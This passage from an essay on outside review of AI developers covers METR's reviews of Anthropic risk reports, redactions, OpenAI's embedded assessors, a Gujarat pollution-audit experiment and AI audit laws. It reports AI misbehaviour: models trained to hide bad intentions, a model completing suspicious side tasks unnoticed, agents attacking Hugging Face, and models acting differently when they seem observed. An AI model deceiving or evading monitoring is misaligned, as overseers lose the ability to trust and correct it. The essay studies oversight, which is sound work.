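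METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model to lower its scores on tests of dangerous skills. Another concerned training that penalizes a model for what it writes in its reasoning, which can teach it to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them. Anthropic first answered that it had done a negligible amount of this training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Outsiders could not have found this error without asking, but METR depended on Anthropic to search its own records and admit what it found.

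To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak test, because if one in five of the relevant staff had known that an answer was false, interviewing one of them at random would have had an 80% chance of missing it. Interviewing ten would have had about an 11% chance.

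METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and followed a similar procedure. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and Anthropic revised its report in response to a first draft of the review. METR then published both versions of the review with a list of the objections it had dropped, two significant and six minor, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic had answered. For the 2025 review, METR gave only the totals, which fell from six significant issues to three.

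### Judging a redaction that readers cannot see

METR judged Anthropic's redactions by four criteria in both reviews. It considered how much Anthropic had removed and from where, and whether it agreed with the stated reasons. It weighed the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in knowing. It also asked whether any redaction was material, meaning relevant to a point where METR disagreed with the report.

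In the 2025 report, Anthropic had marked every cut in place, so readers knew that the rest of the text was intact. METR found the redactions justified on balance because the missing details would plausibly have helped competitors. The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment of the claims concerned how much the newer models differed from earlier ones. They included an estimate of "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the gains from better algorithms. METR relied on this estimate in judging how capable Opus 4 was but could not directly verify it. Readers could not see the estimate, but at METR's suggestion Anthropic told them that it existed.

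The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons". METR noted that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive, and that the fifth also protected the company's operational security. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have had some downside for Anthropic and little benefit for the public, but that Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside.

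These criteria cover only what a company writes down and then removes. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published what it told METR in private, some of which was important. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, but it told METR privately that those experiments had methodological problems and that the true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

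The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on non-public evidence that Anthropic only summarized. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A developer can therefore withhold more evidence from a report without redactions than from a redacted one.

### Vetoes, approvals and the silent exit

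Anthropic had the right to block METR's review of Opus 4.6 entirely. METR said that the two sides were still piloting the process and that it wanted future agreements to limit the company to redactions. Anthropic did not use its veto, although parts of the review were unflattering. For example, Anthropic had written that none of 16 surveyed employees believed the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, but METR pointed out that five of them had first answered positively and changed their answers after the company followed up. During publication review, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. It disclosed this change and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing detail.

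Anthropic's veto was less dangerous because METR could say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. If Anthropic had blocked the review, outsiders could have noticed that it never appeared.

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the danger that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report.

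The terms also included a "silent exit", which let a company withdraw without the public learning of it. This probably made it easier for companies to join, since they could leave without making headlines. But it also means that the four named companies are the ones that stayed. A company missing from the list may have refused, never been asked, or joined and then left, so its absence doesn't show whether it had bad news to hide.

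OpenAI could have blocked METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave three conflicting time horizons. It set tighter terms for a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. The reviewers could still report in the summary that they had found new vulnerabilities, so OpenAI did not insist on a clean result.

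### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Reuters reported that in the following weeks both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that the findings would leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

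On 14 October METR set out its conditions for working with AI companies. It asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Reviewer named in October 2026 |
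|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the reviewer can object publicly | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, and compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison holds only partly, because a bank cannot choose its regulator or negotiate what the inspector may see.

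Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted content. The redaction rule for METR's research-speed study was broader and covered anything non-public.

How much the new rule improves on the old one depends on which categories of information it restricts. Press reports name customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. None of these clearly covers training compute figures, which readers needed to check the research-speed estimate. But the list may be incomplete, and Anthropic's announcement gives compute and training information as examples of what it cannot share with the public.

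### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each on different terms. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside them.

Apollo has six people and four months to test four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining human control and that no model has tried to do so during internal use. The work covers agreed models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

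METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date (training by reward) and can choose its own priorities and experiments within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's October wording, which said that reviewers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.)

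Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of an agreement's limits. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests, any refusals and how these affected its conclusions. It will also give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the one that powered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

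Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. The company will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs and will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish some findings.

The table compares what reviewers could see under the main agreements.

| Agreement | Scope | Records and models | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, Opus 4.6 review | One risk report | Unredacted report, written answers | Through a shared channel |
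| OpenAI, METR and Redwood, monitoring pilot | One monitoring system | Internal code and documents | Some technical staff |
| OpenAI, METR and Redwood, Hugging Face | Seven questions, 18 days of events | About 1,300 transcripts, and one of the two models | Nine researchers |
| Anthropic and METR, third tier | Risks, incidents and practices | Most internal systems | Encouraged to talk |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Four claims, agreed models and dates | Code, training data, unfinished versions of models | Approved staff |
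| OpenAI and METR, November | One training run | Sampled versions of the model, training records | Not specified |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Internal alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | Selected researchers |

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

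OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The pilots are a reasonable first step and include some unusual access, such as METR's to the training run, but they still fall well short of the promise.

### Staff who talk to reviewers

Employees can tell a reviewer which records to request, and this matters most when the company selects the records. Apollo can speak only to staff OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee can't discreetly report a problem through Apollo.

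Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team stopped a test after a bad result. Apollo can look for the test records and, if it can't find them, ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour and honest mistakes, but after a refusal readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, not whether it was a serious failure or a misunderstanding.

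A dispute in October made staff more likely to worry about speaking at all. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", a spokesperson told CNBC (2026). All three had worked closely on the METR report on Hugging Face, according to Mowshowitz. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his characterization and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors.

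Both accounts could be true, since someone can break a confidentiality policy by telling a reviewer something the reviewer needs to know. Whether dismissal was fair depends on what the researchers shared and what their instructions were, and neither is public. Even if OpenAI was entirely within its rights, employees who don't know what they may share have reason to say less. Anthropic's public encouragement to its staff should have the opposite effect, if they believe it.

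### If a reviewer raises no objection

A reviewer may publish no objection because there was nothing to find, because the reviewer missed the problem, or because the company blocked publication. In this invented example, a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's safety case has a serious fault. The reader knows that a review took place and that the reviewer never raises a false alarm. The table gives the reader's revised estimate of that chance when the reviewer publishes no objection.

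| Chance that the reviewer detects a fault | Company blocks no objections | Blocks half | Blocks all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 19% | 30% |
| 60% | 15% | 23% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% | 28% | 30% |

For the middle figure in the first column, a faulty safety case escapes objection 40% of the time, so the chance that a case is faulty when no objection has been published is 0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7), or about 15%. A moderately good reviewer who can always publish reassures the reader more than an excellent one whom the company silences half the time, because the remaining chance of a fault is 15% rather than 19%. Publication rights also achieve little without access, because a reviewer who sees almost nothing will seldom have an objection to publish.

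A right to disclose redactions helps even when the company can still remove the evidence. If reviewers can say that the company removed something that affects the conclusion, readers won't mistake a blocked objection for a finding of no problems. The agreements differ a good deal on this right.

| Terms | Company's power over the text | Can the reviewer reveal cuts? | What a reader may infer from no objection |
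|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 review | Veto and redaction | Yes | METR accepted the point, as far as the records it saw allowed |
| Frontier Risk Report | Approves non-public evidence, and can leave silently | Not specified | Something about the four named companies, nothing about others |
| GPT-5.6 Sol post | Approval | Not specified | Little, because OpenAI could have blocked an objection |
| OpenAI monitoring pilot | Redaction, and only a broad summary | No | Almost nothing about the other contents of the 61 pages |
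| Anthropic, first tier | Approval | Not specified | Little |
| Anthropic, third tier | Narrow redactions | Yes, and dispute them | METR probably found nothing serious in what it examined |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Redaction of confidential information | Yes, with the effect on conclusions | Some support for the four claims, on the agreed models and dates |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Redaction, and nothing on internal-only models | Yes, if the cuts affected its conclusions | Some support for the tests of released models, nothing about internal ones |

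These inferences assume that reviewers speak up when the terms allow it. Reviewers who want future access may hold back, as METR and Redwood acknowledged, so a reader should discount their silence a little even under the best terms. A published objection is much easier to interpret. If a company could have blocked a criticism and didn't, the criticism probably isn't so exaggerated or trivial that the company could easily have disproved it in private.

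### Matching confidence to access

A careful reviewer should also limit its claims to what its access can support. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and others, proposes a scale for this with four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which is close to existing outside testing, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, with limited access to non-public information, and have to take much of what the company tells them on trust. Each higher level requires deeper access and longer work, and permits more confident conclusions. At level 4, the checking is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, which the paper considers strong enough to support international treaties. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for developers of the most capable models, and level 2 as a near-term goal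 for the most advanced of them.

Such a scale would help readers see that two reviewers' findings of "low risk" may not be equally well supported. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic would rank near the bottom, and METR conceded that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. Anthropic's third tier might reach level 2 if METR makes full use of it. But a single number can hide differences between what a reviewer may see and what it may publish. Transluce, for example, will read an internal model's private reasoning but can publish nothing about that model, so its deep access gives the public no assurance.

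Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed a taxonomy of access for tests of dangerous capabilities. They observed that evaluators often receive limited access to models, limited information and little time, which can make their results less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it in practice, so a developer could offer any of the arrangements described here and call it appropriate. Transluce plans to document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, which should at least make its pilot easier to compare with others that use the standard.

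### The case for secrecy and the case for public evidence

Companies worry that embedded reviewers will leak secrets or take them to a rival, which is a reason to limit access. Reviewers can reduce this risk by handling information carefully. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames. In the monitoring pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and their laptops never left the building.

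The other worry is that, even if reviewers behave well, the published report could help malicious actors or speed up rivals. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish made the point about rivals when he defended the research-speed redactions. METR accepted the argument in its 2025 review and judged that publishing the redacted passages would have done little or nothing for safety or transparency, or would even have done harm.

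In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argued that reviewers should publish as much evidence as they can. She argued that an auditor adds little by certifying companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. In her view, the field first needs far more concrete evidence, which outside investigators can help produce and should publish so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

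She expects three benefits from publication. Companies would learn in detail how their rivals handle problems such as monitoring, which for legal and social reasons they can seldom discuss privately. Scientists outside the companies, who gain much less from rapid progress, could help set standards. And readers could tell a rigorous reviewer from a friendly one, which they can't do if both publish only a verdict.

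Rivals can learn from a published safety report, which is one benefit of publishing it but also close to what companies fear. The disagreement is therefore partly about which kinds of information to publish. A company that publishes a better way to monitor its agents loses little and may make the whole industry safer. Training compute figures are harder to classify, because they help outsiders judge how fast a company is moving but also help rivals judge how to catch up. Several of the 2026 agreements treated all non-public information alike, which let companies withhold both monitoring methods and compute figures.

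Transluce will send its full report to OpenAI's safety committee. Sending the full report to a small body protects the secrets and gives the evidence to people who can act on it. But the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI, and it can't provide the range of outside criticism that Cotra wants.

Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable and that the Hugging Face report omitted the prompts and code behind its analysis. She still believes that for anyone who reads that report carefully, "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". Readers of METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic's research speed could not interpret it as well as she could.

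## Who chooses and pays the reviewer: an experiment in Gujarat and the new AI audit laws

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the reviewers they admitted in 2026 and can choose different ones next time. Most auditing works this way. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. They tested an alternative in a randomised experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

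### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and sent their report to the plant and the state pollution regulator.

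The court had tried to keep the auditors honest. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

In practice, plants could shop for a lenient auditor. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed a price had paid about $480 on average, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly $800. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator distrusted the reports so much that it gave most of them only a formal review.

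### Four changes for half the plants

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so no plant could drop an auditor over a bad report. They paid the auditors from a central fund at a flat rate of about $900, which covered the cost of doing the work properly and left a small profit. Technicians from engineering colleges returned unannounced, typically ten days later, to repeat a random fifth of the readings for the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

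Duflo and colleagues argued that the changes depended on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor with a guaranteed fee could have skipped the measurements or taken a bribe, and auditors known for leniency would still have attracted customers without random assignment. Together, the changes made cheating risky. If each reading had an independent one-in-five chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsified ten readings had an 89% chance that technicians would check at least one.

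### What the back-checks found

Near the end of the second year, the technicians also visited a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect them to check. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the technicians found 59% above it.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
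| Technicians' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how far auditors overstated the share of legal readings | 29 points | 5 points |

Auditors who made up readings apparently preferred numbers just under the limit, which would pass without looking too good. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the particle readings still clustered below the limit.

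In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm's readings under the two systems, they found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system, so it had not simply attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. But the improvement came almost entirely from waste water, and the fall in air pollution could have been chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings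 roughly halves the effect, to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argued against capping because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also bad, but they published the capped figures too.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

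The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped at plants under the new system when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that pay had its own effect, but this comparison over time was not randomised. In a typical year, about three in ten plants in each group filed no report, and better auditors did not change that. The study lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

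Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks each plant's auditor without input from auditors or officials, and the plant pays a fixed price.

### How far this applies to AI

The comparison within audit firms applies most directly to AI. The same auditors reported more or less honestly depending on who had hired them and whether anyone would check their work, so a reviewer's good character does not make up for poor arrangements for hiring and oversight. The court's rules on qualifications and rotation did little while plants chose their own auditors.

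AI reviewers have more to lose from a false report than Gujarat's audit firms did. METR publishes under its own name, and specialists scrutinize its work. Duflo and colleagues expected reputation to work better in a market with few auditors, but added that recent American experience suggested it was not enough.

Random assignment would be harder in AI because there are few qualified reviewers, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argued that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Reviewers also need months to learn a company's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments in such cases. A public body could appoint one reviewer to a developer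 for several years without drawing lots. The developer could no longer choose its reviewer, but it could still lobby the public body.

Back-checks need something that two people can measure in the same way. A second reviewer could rerun a benchmark or recount the cheating runs behind one of METR's time horizons. Nobody can remeasure a judgment that a model's catastrophic risk is "very low", so paying reviewers for accuracy on that question would amount to paying them to agree with each other. Many tests are less informative than a pollution reading, even when they are repeatable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about anything outside the test's specific settings.

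A back-check also needs the system to be available soon afterwards. OpenAI deactivated the model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident before outsiders could test it.

The technicians arrived unannounced, but Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its filters harder that day. An AI model may also behave better for an inspector. Krywko reports an August 2026 study in which Transluce kept the tasks the same but changed who appeared to be talking to the model. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, though the effects were small on average. A useful back-check would therefore have to hide who was asking the questions.

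The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down. A better review of an AI developer might inform the public but change little inside the company if nobody has the power to act on it.

### Who pays AI reviewers now

METR takes no fees from the companies it reviews and says it is funded by donations. Its donors have included the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme housed at TED. METR does accept access to models and free use of them from AI companies, and it uses the models for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

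Other reviewers are paid. OpenAI pays some outside testers, and the contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still needs a workable business model.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list conflicts of interest that go beyond fees. A small organisation may come to rely on repeat contracts with one developer. Reviewers who used to work at a developer may still own its shares, and others may hope for a job there. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and overlooked signs of fraud.

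They also describe an older model that combines inspection with insurance. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The association became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. An inspector who also insures a boiler loses money by passing a bad one, so insurance can reward accuracy much as the bonuses did in Gujarat. Insurance works less well for AI catastrophes, which are too rare to price and might cost more than any insurer could pay.

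### Critics on two sides

Some critics think reviewers of AI companies are too close to the companies. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among a company's employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo made the same point about reviewers who go to staff drinks on Friday and then have to criticise people who have become friends. He also thought Anthropic had given up too much safety by reserving a right to redact. Amodei's proposal barred Anthropic from cutting a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards still expected redactions to be political and commercial decisions.

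Personal ties add to the suspicion. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left for METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said the research community has always been small and former company staff are well suited to judging the models.

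METR's reply addresses the fees and the timing, but METR still depends on developers for future access, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on plants for future work. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove, which at least lets readers take it into account.

Other critics suspect a bias in the opposite direction. Curi reports attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. On this view, METR's donors and staff might prefer alarming results. The two groups of critics expect opposite errors, so changing who pays would not satisfy both. A second reviewer could repeat a sample of the original work, as the technicians did in Gujarat, to check whether METR leaned either way.

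*Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an early statement from METR, explained that the organization had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. METR's work has since gone much further, but no law yet gives it or any other American reviewer a right of access to developers.

### Illinois: audits from 2028

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. Under SB 315, the AI Safety Measures Act, each large developer of the most advanced models must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

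The law's strength is the access it gives auditors. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must get everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer publishes in redacted form. The law also gives staff some protection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, with monthly updates to the employee who used it.

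Illinois's rules on appointment look more like the system that failed in Gujarat, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, says that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and that the fee may not depend on the result. In Gujarat, however, an auditor could also expect leniency to win it the next year's contract. Illinois could weaken that incentive by requiring developers to appoint an auditor for several years at a time.

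In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act and the safety framework that the developer wrote for itself. If that framework is weak, an honest audit could still confirm that the company followed it. Honest audits in Gujarat revealed pollution because the plants had to meet limits set by the authorities.

The state may also struggle to check the auditor. According to the software vendor Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send both to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. But DLA Piper (2026) found no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to the unredacted report. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so a court or a later law might still require the developer to disclose it.

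Carahsoft gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can enforce them. These sums are small for the largest AI companies. Bad publicity might worry them more, if the redacted report contains enough information to cause any.

### California and the European Union

California's earlier law on advanced AI, like New York's, only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls this a self-described policy commitment, not an audit mandate. California has since enacted two more bills, AB 1405 and SB 813. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies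 to certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The final terms of both may differ.

A register makes it easier to exclude a bad auditor, but Gujarat also certified its auditors, and certification did little good until someone checked their readings. Protection in lawsuits could make the problem worse if the final law keeps it, because a favourable certificate would be more valuable and developers would have a stronger reason to look for an auditor who would give them one.

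The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out when developers of the riskiest models need independent outside assessments. Developers choose the assessors. They can skip the assessment if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or if they searched and found no qualified assessor. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which binds every developer that sells in Europe.

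The Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, a power much closer to a back-check. The Commission can demand access to a model, appoint its own independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The experts would not depend on the developer for their next job. But the Commission can choose whether to use this power, so its value depends on how often it does. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors knew that technicians would check one reading in five.

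### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and NPR reported that it signalled that there would be no government regulation for now. CNBC noted that it did not specify how the reviewers would be funded, how much access they would get or to whom they would report. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) had already observed that safety testing relied on companies volunteering, and the accord does not change that because it carries no penalties.

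The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and colleagues from both parties proposed on 23 July 2026, would go further. It would set national standards for independent audits and incident reporting, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI has endorsed the audit requirement, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. The bill had not passed by mid-September, when Curi described a general consensus that Washington was unlikely to act quickly. Its sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, so a final version might replace the Illinois audits.

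| Scheme | Who chooses the reviewer | Check on the reviewer's work | Penalty for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's experiment | Random draw | Unannounced back-checks on a fifth of readings | Fines, closure, loss of power |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | State receives a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code and AI Act | Developer | Commission may appoint its own experts | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
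| White House accord | Developer | None announced | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Probably the developer | Government may revoke a licence | Depends on the final text |

All four AI schemes probably leave the choice of reviewer to the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license competing verification organisations and could withdraw a licence if a verifier's work proved unreliable in practice, according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model of regulation. Competition could improve the methods, but verifiers could also compete on leniency, as Gujarat's auditors did. The threat of losing the licence is meant to discourage this, but Gujarat's regulator already had the power to withdraw licences under the old system, and it rarely mattered because nobody was remeasuring the pollution.

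The threat would be weaker still if the government learned of a bad verifier only after a disaster. Fathom itself wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps in their safety measures early. Germer (2026) argued in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight would begin too late because the bill provides no truly independent verification and no duty to keep records as events happen. Congress could fix much of this by adding unannounced back-checks, in which a government laboratory reruns a random sample of each verifier's tests on the same version of the model.

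## How to tell a justified adjustment from manipulation

Back-checks catch fabricated data, as they did in Gujarat. In most of the other cases the data were real, and people disagreed about what someone had excluded, reclassified or corrected. Repeating the test seldom settles such a dispute, so a reviewer has to judge the adjustment itself.

Every headline result involves adjustments, and many of them make it more accurate. An adjustment is manipulation if the developer makes it because of the result it gives but presents it as made for another reason. Outsiders can rarely see a developer's reasons, but they can ask six questions about what the developer did.

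1. Is there a reason for the adjustment that does not depend on the result? A crash in the test software is a reason to leave out a run, whatever the run would have shown.
2. Did the developer fix the rule before it knew the result? Nobody can choose a rule for its effect on data that do not exist yet.
3. Does the same rule apply to the comparison group? A developer that gives its own model five attempts and a rival's model one has not compared them.
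4. Has the developer published the unadjusted figure? Readers who have both figures can see how much the adjustment contributes.
5. Does the conclusion survive other defensible choices? If not, it depends on the choice as much as on the data.
6. Can an outsider redo the adjustment? That takes the raw data, the rule, and enough detail to apply it.

One bad answer does not condemn an adjustment. Several bad answers mean that readers have little except the developer's word for the headline result.

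### How ordinary choices produce false results

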